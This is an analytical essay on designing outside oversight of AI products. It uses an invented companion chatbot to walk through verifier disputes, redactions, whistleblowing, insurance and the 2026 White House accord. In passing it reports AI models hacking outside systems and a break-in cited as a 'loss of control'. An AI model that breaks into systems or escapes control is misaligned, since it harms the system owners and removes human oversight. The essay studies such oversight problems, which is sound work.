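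| What worked best | The regulator's own tests, and fines for poor risk assessments | Published results that outsiders could collect and recheck |
| Fines | €870m from three companies by 3 December 2026 | None known by 2025 |

### When complaints work

Complaints helped start the Temu case but did almost nothing in New York. Shoppers can see that a toy is coming apart, and BEUC could gather such cases and take them to a regulator with the power to buy and test the same toys. Rejected job applicants in New York see only the rejection, which gives them little evidence for a complaint.

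The invented chatbot involves both situations. Families can read an unsafe reply and complain about it, so a regulator could learn a lot from a well-run complaints system. But families can't see whether the company skipped its crisis test before an update, so somebody has to check that directly.

Random checks would have found far more violations in New York than complaints did. Suppose 500 employers used software that the law covers and 300 of them had no published audit. At one complaint a year, the city would need 300 years to reach them all, even if every complaint was justified and named a different employer. If it inspected 50 of the 500 at random each year, it would find about 30 in the first year, and the other employers would know they had a one in ten chance of being inspected the next year.

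The difficulty is knowing which 500 to draw from. *Null Compliance* says the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, so it can read employers' websites but can't make them explain how they use a score. If every large employer had to file a signed statement each year saying whether it uses such software and how much weight the result carries, inspectors would have a list. An employer that uses the software would have to lie to the city to stay off the list, which is riskier than posting nothing on its website.

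## How would a disagreement over one model be settled?

Regulators in Brussels and New York were mostly looking for companies that had skipped a duty or done it badly. A dispute is harder to handle when the company and a competent verifier have both tested the product and got different results. Suppose this happens with the invented companion chatbot. Its developer reports that 2% of its replies to users in crisis were unsafe, and the verifier reports 5%, a gap too large to be due to chance. Crises also make up an unusually large share of the complaints about the product. The chatbot is already on sale and handles about 20,000 crisis conversations a year.

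The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, has a detailed timetable for reports and replies. It wouldn't apply to this product, but it would leave states free to protect minors from harmful AI. Suppose a state copies the timetable into a law on companion chatbots and gives its own regulator the role that the bill gives the federal Under Secretary.

### The first 30 days

| Latest day | Who acts | What they do | What the public can see |
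|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Verifier | Sends its report to the regulator and the company at the same time | Nothing |
| 14 | Company | Tells the verifier what it has done, or will do, about the recommended fixes | Nothing |
| 21 | Verifier | Gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough | Nothing |
| 30 | Company | Sends the regulator the verifier's opinion and the main findings; publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report | Summary and redacted report |
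| 60 | Regulator | Rules on the redactions, if an attorney general objected to them on day 30 | Possibly a fuller report |

The timetable gives the company no separate chance to argue that the verifier is wrong. Its answer on day 14 should describe its fixes, so it would have to include any objections in that letter. This is a gap in the procedure, because here the two sides disagree about the number. They could use the two weeks to exchange transcripts and score both sets of conversations under both definitions of "unsafe".

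Suppose, as in the earlier example, that different definitions explain nearly all of the gap, because only the verifier counts replies that ignore a clear sign of crisis. Over a year, the two definitions give about 400 and 1,000 unsafe replies. More testing can't settle whether the other 600 should count. The regulator has to decide, preferably after hearing from crisis workers and the families, and should then use the same definition for every later test.

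After removing duplicates from the 30 complaints about crises, the regulator has 24 cases. In 15 of them, the trouble began after more than three weeks of regular use, which neither the developer nor the verifier covered because both tested with short scripts. The regulator therefore orders a repeat assessment, which the bill allows at any time to reproduce a finding, check a fix or follow up an incident. The bill's wording seems to let the same verifier repeat its own work, but a second verifier would be better because the first could make the same mistake twice.

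Suppose the second verifier runs 600 long conversations modelled on the saved ones and finds 54 unsafe replies, or 9%, with a 95% interval from about 6.7% to 11.3%. If half of the chatbot's crisis conversations come after three weeks of use, its overall rate of unsafe replies is about 7%, or 1,400 a year, so both earlier figures were too low.

### While the chatbot stays on sale

None of these steps takes the chatbot off the market. At the 5% rate, it would give about 82 unsafe replies in the 30 days before the public saw anything.

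Under the bill's faster route, the verifier makes a 72-hour referral for a possible emergency order, but only for imminent catastrophic risks. In the state's version, the trigger might be an immediate danger to users' lives, and the verifier would refer the case to the regulator.

In an emergency order, the Secretary could restrict a model only for certain people or uses, or only when a particular safeguard is missing, rather than ban it entirely. For the chatbot, this could mean no users under 18, or no conversations longer than an hour until a crisis filter is working. The Secretary would have to state in the order what would end it, and answer any request to lift it within 14 days. The order would also cover retrained versions of the model and, unless the Secretary chose otherwise, new models trained largely on its outputs. Without that rule, a company could avoid the order by retraining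 the chatbot slightly and giving it a new name.

Most faults are serious without being emergencies, and the July text gives no official a clear power to order a fix for these. The company must describe what it plans to do, and a court could fine it for a false or late description, but it could truthfully say that it plans to do nothing. The Under Secretary's regulations might close this gap, because they would have to cover "circumstances mandating corrective action".

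Other proposals differ on who should be able to stop a model. Fathom compared three in June 2026. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have let attorneys general ask a court for an order. Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or deter the release of a model that an outside assessment found unacceptably risky. OpenAI would have given the government an advisory role.

States can already go to court over products in use. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, he cited the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The break-in happened in July, so the state took about four months just to file. For the chatbot, it seems reasonable to let the regulator order cheap safeguards itself but require it to go to court for a full ban.

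### If nobody decides

Under the bill, a company that missed the day 14 or day 30 deadline could owe up to $1m for each day it was late, and a verifier that missed its own deadline could lose its licence. But the Under Secretary has no deadline for acting on an assessment, and if nobody acts, the product stays on sale unchanged. The company therefore benefits from every week of delay, which gives it a reason to send the regulator long technical objections.

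Emergency orders also lapse unless the Secretary follows up in time, which favours the developer. The Secretary can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different. This is reasonable, since an official who has lost interest in a case shouldn't be able to keep a business closed. If a product had to stay off the market until someone approved it, a regulator could block it by doing nothing.

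A possible compromise would make the default depend on how much a mistake would cost. If the regulator hadn't decided by day 45, the verifier's cheap and reversible recommendations would take effect until it did, but the expensive ones wouldn't. Suppose the verifier had recommended that trained crisis workers read flagged conversations, as Moore and colleagues suggested for chatbots in general. The chatbot has about 55 crisis conversations a day. Reading them at 20 minutes each would take about 18 hours a day and cost roughly $22,000 a month at $40 an hour. If the filter also flagged three harmless conversations for every real crisis, the cost would be about $88,000 a month. At the 7% rate, the chatbot would give about 115 unsafe replies a month. Most companies of this size could probably afford the workers, while withdrawing the chatbot would cost them all of its revenue.

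This rule would give a private verifier some temporary power over a company, and a hostile or careless verifier could abuse it. But the regulator could end that power at any time by making a decision. The rule would also make it harder for the regulator to favour a company by staying silent.

### What the company may cut from the report

On day 30, the company publishes its own summary of the verifier's findings and a redacted copy of the report. The bill allows redactions only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security or personal privacy, and the public copy must describe and justify them. Some of these reasons are vague enough to cover almost anything embarrassing. For the chatbot, the arguments might go like this:

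| Passage in the verifier's report | The company's reason for cutting it | A fair ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Phrases that reliably get past the crisis filter | Public safety | Cut the phrases, but keep the finding that users can get past the filter |
| Details that could identify a user | Privacy | Cut them |
| The full system prompt | Trade secret | Cut the text, but describe the instruction that caused the trouble |
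| The 5% figure | It would show attackers a weakness | Keep it |
| The company ran its own test five times and published the best result | Confidential records | Keep it |

A redaction is legitimate if readers still learn what the verifier found, how serious it is and that something was removed. A redaction that misleads them about the result is suppression.

Only officials can ask for a review of the redactions. The verifier could refer an excessive redaction to the attorneys general as a violation, though it would be reporting its own client. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish the verifier's day 21 opinion, and it exempts government-held reports from freedom of information requests. So the public might read that 5% of replies were unsafe without learning that the verifier thought the company's fix inadequate. Adding that opinion to the published documents would be an easy improvement.

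AI companies and their evaluators argued about the same questions in the autumn of 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said evaluators should have "editorial independence". When sources said in October that both companies were still seeking strict control, Anthropic told Reuters that the evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

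But contracts may not match these statements. Reuters saw one that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Someone familiar with past negotiations said that what a company considers its crucial intellectual property can also be what a reader needs to judge a model's risk. It is therefore important to agree in advance on who decides.

Anthropic's October terms for METR are a partial answer. Six METR employees have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR can object publicly to a redaction but can't reveal what was under it, so readers would learn that the two sides disagreed, but not who was right. An opinion piece in Financial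 Express suggests that a neutral reviewer with security expertise decide what to withhold where publication could cause harm. The public version would still include the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for any redactions and the existence of any serious disagreement. For the chatbot, the regulator could appoint such a reviewer and get a ruling well within the bill's 30 days.

A company can also keep a finding from readers by withdrawing from an assessment. When METR assessed four developers' internal models in early 2026, it let each company withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. METR disclosed this, and also that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its assessment. All four companies appear in the published report, but if one had withdrawn, readers might never have known,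 whereas a redaction leaves a gap in the text. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer couldn't withdraw.

Delay can have a similar effect. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They got a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. According to Mother Jones, there was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. A company that handed over the chatbot's logs at the last minute could leave a small verifier in the same position. The bill fines companies that don't give "timely access" and requires verifiers to record any important limits in their reports. A log showing when each file arrived would make both rules easier to enforce.

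### When an employee talks to the verifier

Suppose an engineer at the chatbot company tells the verifier about the four worse test runs. The company might see this as a leak of confidential information, while the verifier might think interviews are meant to uncover this kind of information.

OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in October 2026 shows how badly this can go. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation that he had leaked company secrets, which he denied. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him only verbally, and without details, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR.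 "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

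OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the decisions to fire three safety researchers "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". Their statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, also referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described. OpenAI told NPR that all three had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

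The public record doesn't show who is right. OpenAI hasn't said what the further breach was, and it may have legal reasons not to. The three former employees have an interest in their own account being believed. But even if every dismissal was justified, employees who don't know what they're allowed to disclose are likely to say less to evaluators.

The three safety researchers OpenAI fired asked the company in a letter to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls such rules a key early test of the company's promises. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Its November agreement with Apollo Research limits what Apollo can publish from staff interviews, but gives employees less guidance on what they may safely say.

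METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. For the chatbot, the rule could let any employee answer the verifier's questions within the scope of the assessment and require the verifier to keep trade secrets confidential. The company could contest what the verifier publishes but could not punish the employee for answering. It would still need to be able to fire someone who copied its source code for a rival. If it dismissed an employee within, say, a year of an interview, the rule could require it to give the regulator its reasons and evidence in confidence, so that someone outside the company could check whether the dismissal was related to the interview.

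### How families could force a second test

The regulator in this example chose to read the complaints and order a repeat assessment, but a busier regulator, or one friendlier to the developer, might not have. Under the bill, the Under Secretary could leave the families' reports unread, and no one else can order a repeat. Developers must publish a way for people to contact them, but the bill doesn't require them to reply. An affected group's best hope would be a state attorney general, who could challenge redactions and sue over violations but couldn't order another assessment.

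A law could instead let the group force a decision without relying on anyone's goodwill. The families would hand over their 24 saved conversations, and a verifier would replay each one 20 times up to the point where the chatbot had given an unsafe reply, using the version that was live at the time. A conversation would count if at least three of the 20 new replies were unsafe. If five conversations counted, the regulator would have to order a full repeat assessment or refuse in writing within 30 days.

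These thresholds would be hard to reach by chance. If every reply had a 2% chance of being unsafe, as the developer's figure suggests, fewer than 1% of conversations would count, and the chance of five counting would be below one in a million. The test would be cheap because it takes only 480 replies. It would also discourage a rival company from flooding the regulator with invented complaints, because the chatbot would have to repeat the fault.

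Passing the test would show that particular situations make the chatbot fail repeatedly, which an average over short scripts can hide. The developer's 2% could still be right, since the families chose conversations that had gone badly. For the replay to work, the company would have to keep old versions of the chatbot. If it had deleted the one the families used, the regulator could order the full assessment without the replay, so that deleting evidence wouldn't help the company.

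### Taking away one role at a time

Without the developer's cooperation, the verifier could still test the public product and find its 5%. But it couldn't score the developer's transcripts, so neither side would discover that they were mainly disagreeing about a definition. The four worse test runs would stay in the company's files. The verifier's mistakes would also be harder to spot, because the company often knows best when a tester has used an old version or the wrong settings.

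Without the verifier, the regulator would have only the developer's 2% figure and the families' 24 cases. The developer's figure already implies 400 unsafe replies a year, so 24 complaints wouldn't contradict it. A careful official might even think the complaints confirmed it. Nobody would notice that the developer's definition of an unsafe reply left out replies that ignored a cry for help, or be able to check the families' cases.

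Without the government, everyone might know about the 5%, but nobody could order a second test or choose between the definitions. The company could replace its verifier the following year with one that used the narrower definition and got 2%. Readers might mistake this for an improvement, and an error by the new verifier would go unnoticed as long as it suited the company.

Without the families, the developer, verifier and regulator could cooperate honestly and still get the wrong answer. The developer and verifier would agree on a definition of an unsafe reply, the developer would retrain the chatbot, and a new round of short scripts might show an unsafe-reply rate of 1%. The regulator would close the case. But if the rate in long conversations were still 9%, the chatbot would go on giving about 1,000 unsafe replies a year, as many as the verifier's original rate of 5% had implied.

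## Would a single regulator, compulsory insurance or voluntary pledges work better?

Dividing oversight among four parties is complicated, and a simpler design might work nearly as well. A government could give one regulator the power to approve models before release. It could make developers pay for the harm they cause and buy insurance to cover it. It could accept developers' voluntary pledges, as the White House did in September 2026. Or it could license competing verifiers and give affected groups no role, as most of the 2026 proposals do.

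| Design | Technical knowledge | Speed | Independence from developers | What harmed people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator approves models before release | Hard to recruit | Slow, and much slower if short of staff | Good on pay, but companies need to win over only one office | A product withdrawal, but no money |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance | Good, if insurers hire specialists | Fast | Good for losses the insurer would have to pay | Money, if they can prove the cause |
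| Voluntary pledges | Very good | As fast as the companies like | Poor | Nothing specific |
| Competing licensed verifiers | Good | Fast, because clients avoid slow ones | Poor, if developers choose | Usually nothing |

### One regulator that approves models before release

A drug company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted the evidence from its clinical trials, whereas the invented chatbot stayed on sale while people argued about it. A single regulator would also see every developer's results, and developers couldn't look for a more lenient one. If it approved a dangerous model, it would be clear who was to blame.

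The regulator would first have to hire people who understand the models. Hatheway, who argues for independent testing by comparing AI with drugs, reports that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. Nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown that a government can recruit some of these people, though the institute doesn't have to decide whether companies may release their products.

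It is also hard to say what the regulator would be approving. A drug trial tests whether one medicine helps patients with one condition, while people use a general-purpose model for thousands of things. Even for medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was still asking for advice in August 2026 on how to regulate generative AI. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency suggested a "competency assessment" based loosely on how doctors train, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. It also noted that a device maker might have to monitor an underlying model that another company built. The agency's discussion paper set no requirements.

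A single regulator would also have to keep up with the pace of releases. Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks in autumn 2026, or one about every 12 days. If each review took 30 days, the regulator would usually have two or three Google models under review, and at 90 days it would have about seven. With enough staff, this wouldn't reduce the number of releases, because each model would come out one or three months later. But a small shortage of staff would soon cause long delays. Two teams that each spent 30 days on a model would together finish one every 15 days, more slowly than Google released them, so a queue would grow. After a year, a new model would wait about 80 days for its review to start, even if the regulator reviewed only Google's models.

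Requiring approval can also keep a dangerous version in use for longer. The invented chatbot, at its 7% rate, gives about 115 unsafe replies a month. Waiting 30 days for approval of an update that would halve that number would cause nearly 60 extra unsafe replies. Any approval rule would need a fast route for safety fixes, and someone to check that companies used it only for those fixes.

A UK commission on AI in health care has proposed provisional licences as a partial answer, named after the "L" plates that learner drivers put on their cars (Mills, 2026, *AI Medicine Regulation Gets L-Plate Approval Plan*). A manufacturer would have to prove that its product was safe in real use before getting full approval, and keep monitoring it in case its behaviour changed. For the chatbot, a provisional licence might allow a few thousand adult users for three months, long enough to find the failures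 that appear after weeks of use.

A tax-funded regulator doesn't need developers' fees, but developers can still lobby the politicians above it. President Trump's June order on early government access to models originally allowed 90 days for the voluntary review, but the version he signed allowed 30. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico, which called this "the AI industry's latest victory". Smaller companies can also lose out. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that large developers met White House officials in August about the government's testing rules, while smaller labs were unhappy that the rules were private.

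A regulator's approval does little for people after they are harmed. The regulator could withdraw the product, but it wouldn't compensate them. It would also have a reason to doubt their complaints, because accepting them would mean admitting it had approved something dangerous.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

According to an essay in Noema, US law generally holds AI developers liable only if they failed to take a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a state report, makes the best argument for relying on liability, which is that the cost to a company rises automatically with the risk, and the company chooses its own safeguards, which it is often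 best placed to do.

But a company that can't pay a judgment has little reason to fear it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at LawAI, wants the law to make frontier developers carry insurance. His essay in AI Frontiers argues that an insurer has a better reason than a paid auditor to judge risk accurately, because it loses money on claims if it charges too little and loses the client if it charges too much. The insurer can also hire the same specialists as a verifier and refuse to continue cover until the developer fixes a fault. The government would only have to set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers could pay, and neither task takes much knowledge of AI.

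Insurers have funded safety assessments before. Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products, began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed an honest assessment of electricity because they paid when buildings burned. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. Insurers may even have more reason than their clients to reduce risk. As LawAI points out, making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, so an insurer that covers most of the street gains more from it than the owner does.

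Insurance would not hold up releases. Weil proposes yearly policies that cover a developer's whole business, with a new assessment if the company starts a new frontier training run, publishes a model's weights or builds a system with unevaluated abilities. Insurers would charge more for systems they found hard to assess, so developers could save money by being open about their systems. Insurers have few past claims on which to base prices, but they had no history of satellite losses when they first covered launches, and Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018.

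The scheme is poorly suited to harms that are hard to trace or price. Under strict liability, a family needn't prove that the chatbot company was careless, but it must still prove that the chatbot caused the injury. Suppose the chatbot does $20m of harm a year and courts can trace a tenth of it. The insurer expects $2m in claims, so it has no reason to insist on a $5m fix, even one that would prevent all the harm. If saved conversations and access to the company's logs raised the traceable share to 30%, expected claims would rise to $6m and the insurer would have reason to insist on the fix. Some harms have no obvious price, such as the lost vote of someone who relied on a wrong registration deadline.

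The other is a disaster too large to insure. Suppose a developer worth $200bn could spend $500m on a safeguard that removes a 0.1% chance of a $10tn disaster. The safeguard is worth $10bn to the world, but only $200m to the developer, which can't lose more than the $200bn it has. If the law also made the developer buy $100bn of insurance, the safeguard would be worth $300m to the developer and its insurer together, still less than it costs. A much richer developer might pay for the safeguard without being required to. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus sets out a path to a valuation above $2tn, at which the safeguard would be worth $2bn to its shareholders. But if the disaster wiped out the value of those shares, they couldn't be used to compensate anyone.

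Weil accepts that insurance can't cover such disasters and suggests additions to it. One copies a US law on nuclear accidents, under which the operators of all licensed reactors contribute after an accident at any of them. If five developers worth $200bn each had to share the cost of a disaster that any of them caused, the safeguard would be worth $1bn to them as a group, and the other four would have reason to insist on it. But they would first have to find out that it was missing, and a competitor is unlikely to tell them. Weil would also have courts award punitive damages after near misses. If the developer had a 10% chance of a near miss, an award of $100bn each time would bring its expected damages to the full $10bn. A judge would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and the developer's lawyers would dispute the figures.

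Other proposals bring in outside money. Trout (2024) would have the government indemnify developers against AI disasters and charge them a compulsory risk-based fee for each training run. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn regular payments but can lose their stake if a defined disaster happens. These schemes might compensate some victims, but they are less likely to make developers careful unless someone can price the risk well. Weil concedes that for the most extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would keep those risks under public oversight, so the government would still need AI expertise.

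Of these designs, only insurance would pay people who are harmed, but insurers would also have reason to fight their claims and to settle on condition that families keep quiet. The liability rule proposed in LawAI's comments would let developers and users waive liability by contract, except for harm to third parties. A companion chatbot's user is a party to the contract, so the company could put a waiver in its terms of service.

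### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. The strongest argument for it is how quickly it was made. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began thinking about the accord at a state dinner the week before and drafted it himself. Congress, which had the FRONTIER Act from July, had still not passed it. Another argument for the accord is that the people carrying it out know the models better than any outsider.

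The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the terms. Each company agreed to have:

- internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, on matters such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and stop them breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks the controls and fixes problems;
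- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply (NDTV Profit, *Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps On Frontier Responsibilities*, 2026). Companies can also decide whether to publish the auditors' findings (Business Today, *Trump’s AI push*). Auditors are to assess whether the controls "are operating as intended", so a company could pass with weak controls that work as it intended. The accord doesn't mention users in crisis, complaints or affected groups. Microsoft's and Amazon's leaders attended the meeting but didn't sign (Stan, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, 2026).

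Follow-up has been slower than the drafting. The administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*) and agreed the first deadlines with the companies on 3 December, nine weeks after the signing. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date, according to a White House statement (quoted in CNA 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). Auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

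Two news reports from that week show how uneven self-policing can be. On 28 September OpenAI said it was holding back a model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed to meet safety standards in internal tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026). The next day, as Basu recounts, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The company took the failed tests seriously but apparently not the other warnings, which outsiders learned about only from a newspaper.

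The accord may have more legal force than its wording suggests. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards matter in US courts because judges decide negligence by asking what a reasonable company would do, not only what most companies do. If a signatory never hired an auditor and its model then caused harm, a victim's lawyer could use the pledge to show that the company knew an audit was a reasonable precaution. The victim would still have to show that an audit would have prevented the harm. A company can also reduce this legal risk by promising less in its next pledge.

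### Verifiers who compete for clients

Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* rejects voluntary pledges because companies have no consistent incentive to put the public first. Fathom prefers licensed verifiers, and would give developers that use them legal certainty and some protection from lawsuits. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, defends the FRONTIER Act's version of this system. King expects a market for verification to attract engineers from the major AI companies, veterans of the insurance industry and staff from government testing institutes. Verifiers can update their methods as models change, which a statute can't do, and they would build track records.

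King also writes that no developer wants a verifier known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charges more. The wish to avoid incompetent verifiers is reassuring, but the other two preferences fit Scholl's prediction that verifiers will meet the government's minimum rules while competing on speed and cost. Thorough testing is slow. Suppose one verifier takes five days, charges $100,000 and finds half of all serious faults, while another takes 20 days, charges $400,000 and finds 90%. If the developer loses $1m in sales for each day of delay, the quick verifier saves it $15.3m, almost all of it from the shorter wait. A legal minimum testing period would remove most of that advantage and let verifiers compete on how many serious faults they find.

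King relies on the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers rigorous. Scholl thinks this threat is too weak, given how rating agencies behaved with government certification. Scholl adds that a verifier in Fathom's scheme has only one sanction, which is to refuse certification and so lose the fee. In Hadfield and Clark's original scheme, a private regulator could fine or otherwise penalise a company and still keep it as a client.

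Scholl also doubts the claim by Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, that independent verifiers can "insulate the facts" from political choices, since vaccines are safe but still politically contested. The chatbot example supports Scholl, because better testing can't determine whether a cheerful reply that ignores a cry for help counts as unsafe. Without the families, a verifier would decide that privately with its client. The families' complaints would also give the government an independent way to learn that a verifier had been lenient, at least for harms that people notice.

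### Objections to dividing the work

Critics can fairly say that divided oversight takes longer. Suppose the developer's tests take 21 days, a verifier's tests take 28 and a government review takes 30. Together they take 79 days if done one after another, or 51 if the verifier and the government both start when the developer finishes. Affected groups add almost no time, because most of their evidence comes from use after release.

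Oversight would cost large developers little relative to their spending. For a company with $100bn of capital spending a year, the levy that Koivula and Tlaie propose would be $50m. Even if government supervision and support for affected groups each cost as much again, the total would be $150m, or 0.15% of that spending. A chatbot company with $5m in revenue that paid $300,000 for a verifier and $100,000 for insurance would spend 8% of its revenue on them. King praises the FRONTIER Act for scaling its duties to a company's size, but this exempts small companies whose products can still hurt people. Shared tests for common products would be cheaper than a separate audit for each. Because skilled testers are scarce, insurers and regulators should use a verifier's results where they can and repeat only a sample of the tests.

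Blame can also be harder to assign when several parties check a model, because each can claim that another should have caught the fault. When Smart Check went wrong, Amsterdam's officials could cite two approvals. A single regulator doesn't solve this, because a developer can say that the regulator approved its product. It seems better to keep the developer liable whatever the others concluded, and to record what each party knew and when, which an insurer would also want before paying a claim.

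Companies may also do only what the checkers look for. Weil argues this about laws that protect verified companies from lawsuits. Under such a law, a company gains only from the precautions that earn the protection, whereas it would otherwise gain from any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If passing a test of 200 scripted messages protected the chatbot company, it would have no legal reason to study what happens after three weeks of use.

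A verified label may reassure people more than it should. Suppose an audit leads the chatbot company to cut its rate of unsafe replies from 5% to 3%, but the label attracts more users and crisis conversations rise from 20,000 to 50,000 a year. Unsafe replies would rise from 1,000 to 1,500 a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state their conditions and lapse when those conditions change. A label that did the same would mislead fewer people than one that said only "verified".

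### Which rivals fit with the four roles?

Compulsory insurance fits best. An insurer could choose and pay the verifier, which would then answer to someone who loses money if the assessment is wrong. Fortune (2026) published an argument that independent verification would let a market in frontier AI insurance emerge, and also reported that Miles Brundage thinks insurers or investors might require audits. Weil thinks an amendment to the FRONTIER Act could connect insurance and verification. He would also make insurers disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, so affected groups could compare the assessments with their own cases. The groups would still need their own access to conversation logs, because the insurer profits when claims fail.

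The government could require approval before release for a narrow set of models instead of for every update. The events that would make an insurer reassess a developer, such as a new frontier training run or the publication of a model's weights, could also trigger a government review. The government needs the expertise for these reviews anyway, because insurers have little reason to price the worst disasters correctly. Provisional approval would suit products for children or patients, and verifiers and affected groups would supply the evidence for the full licence.

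The accord's internal teams and board committees could form part of the developer's role. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A law would also have to specify who picks the auditor, what the auditor must publish and when the audit must finish. Companies that already intend to hire an independent auditor would lose little, while the others would have to hire one.

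Strict liability conflicts with protecting verified companies from lawsuits. If certification stopped families from suing, the insurer would have no claims to pay and so no reason to care whether the verifier had been thorough.
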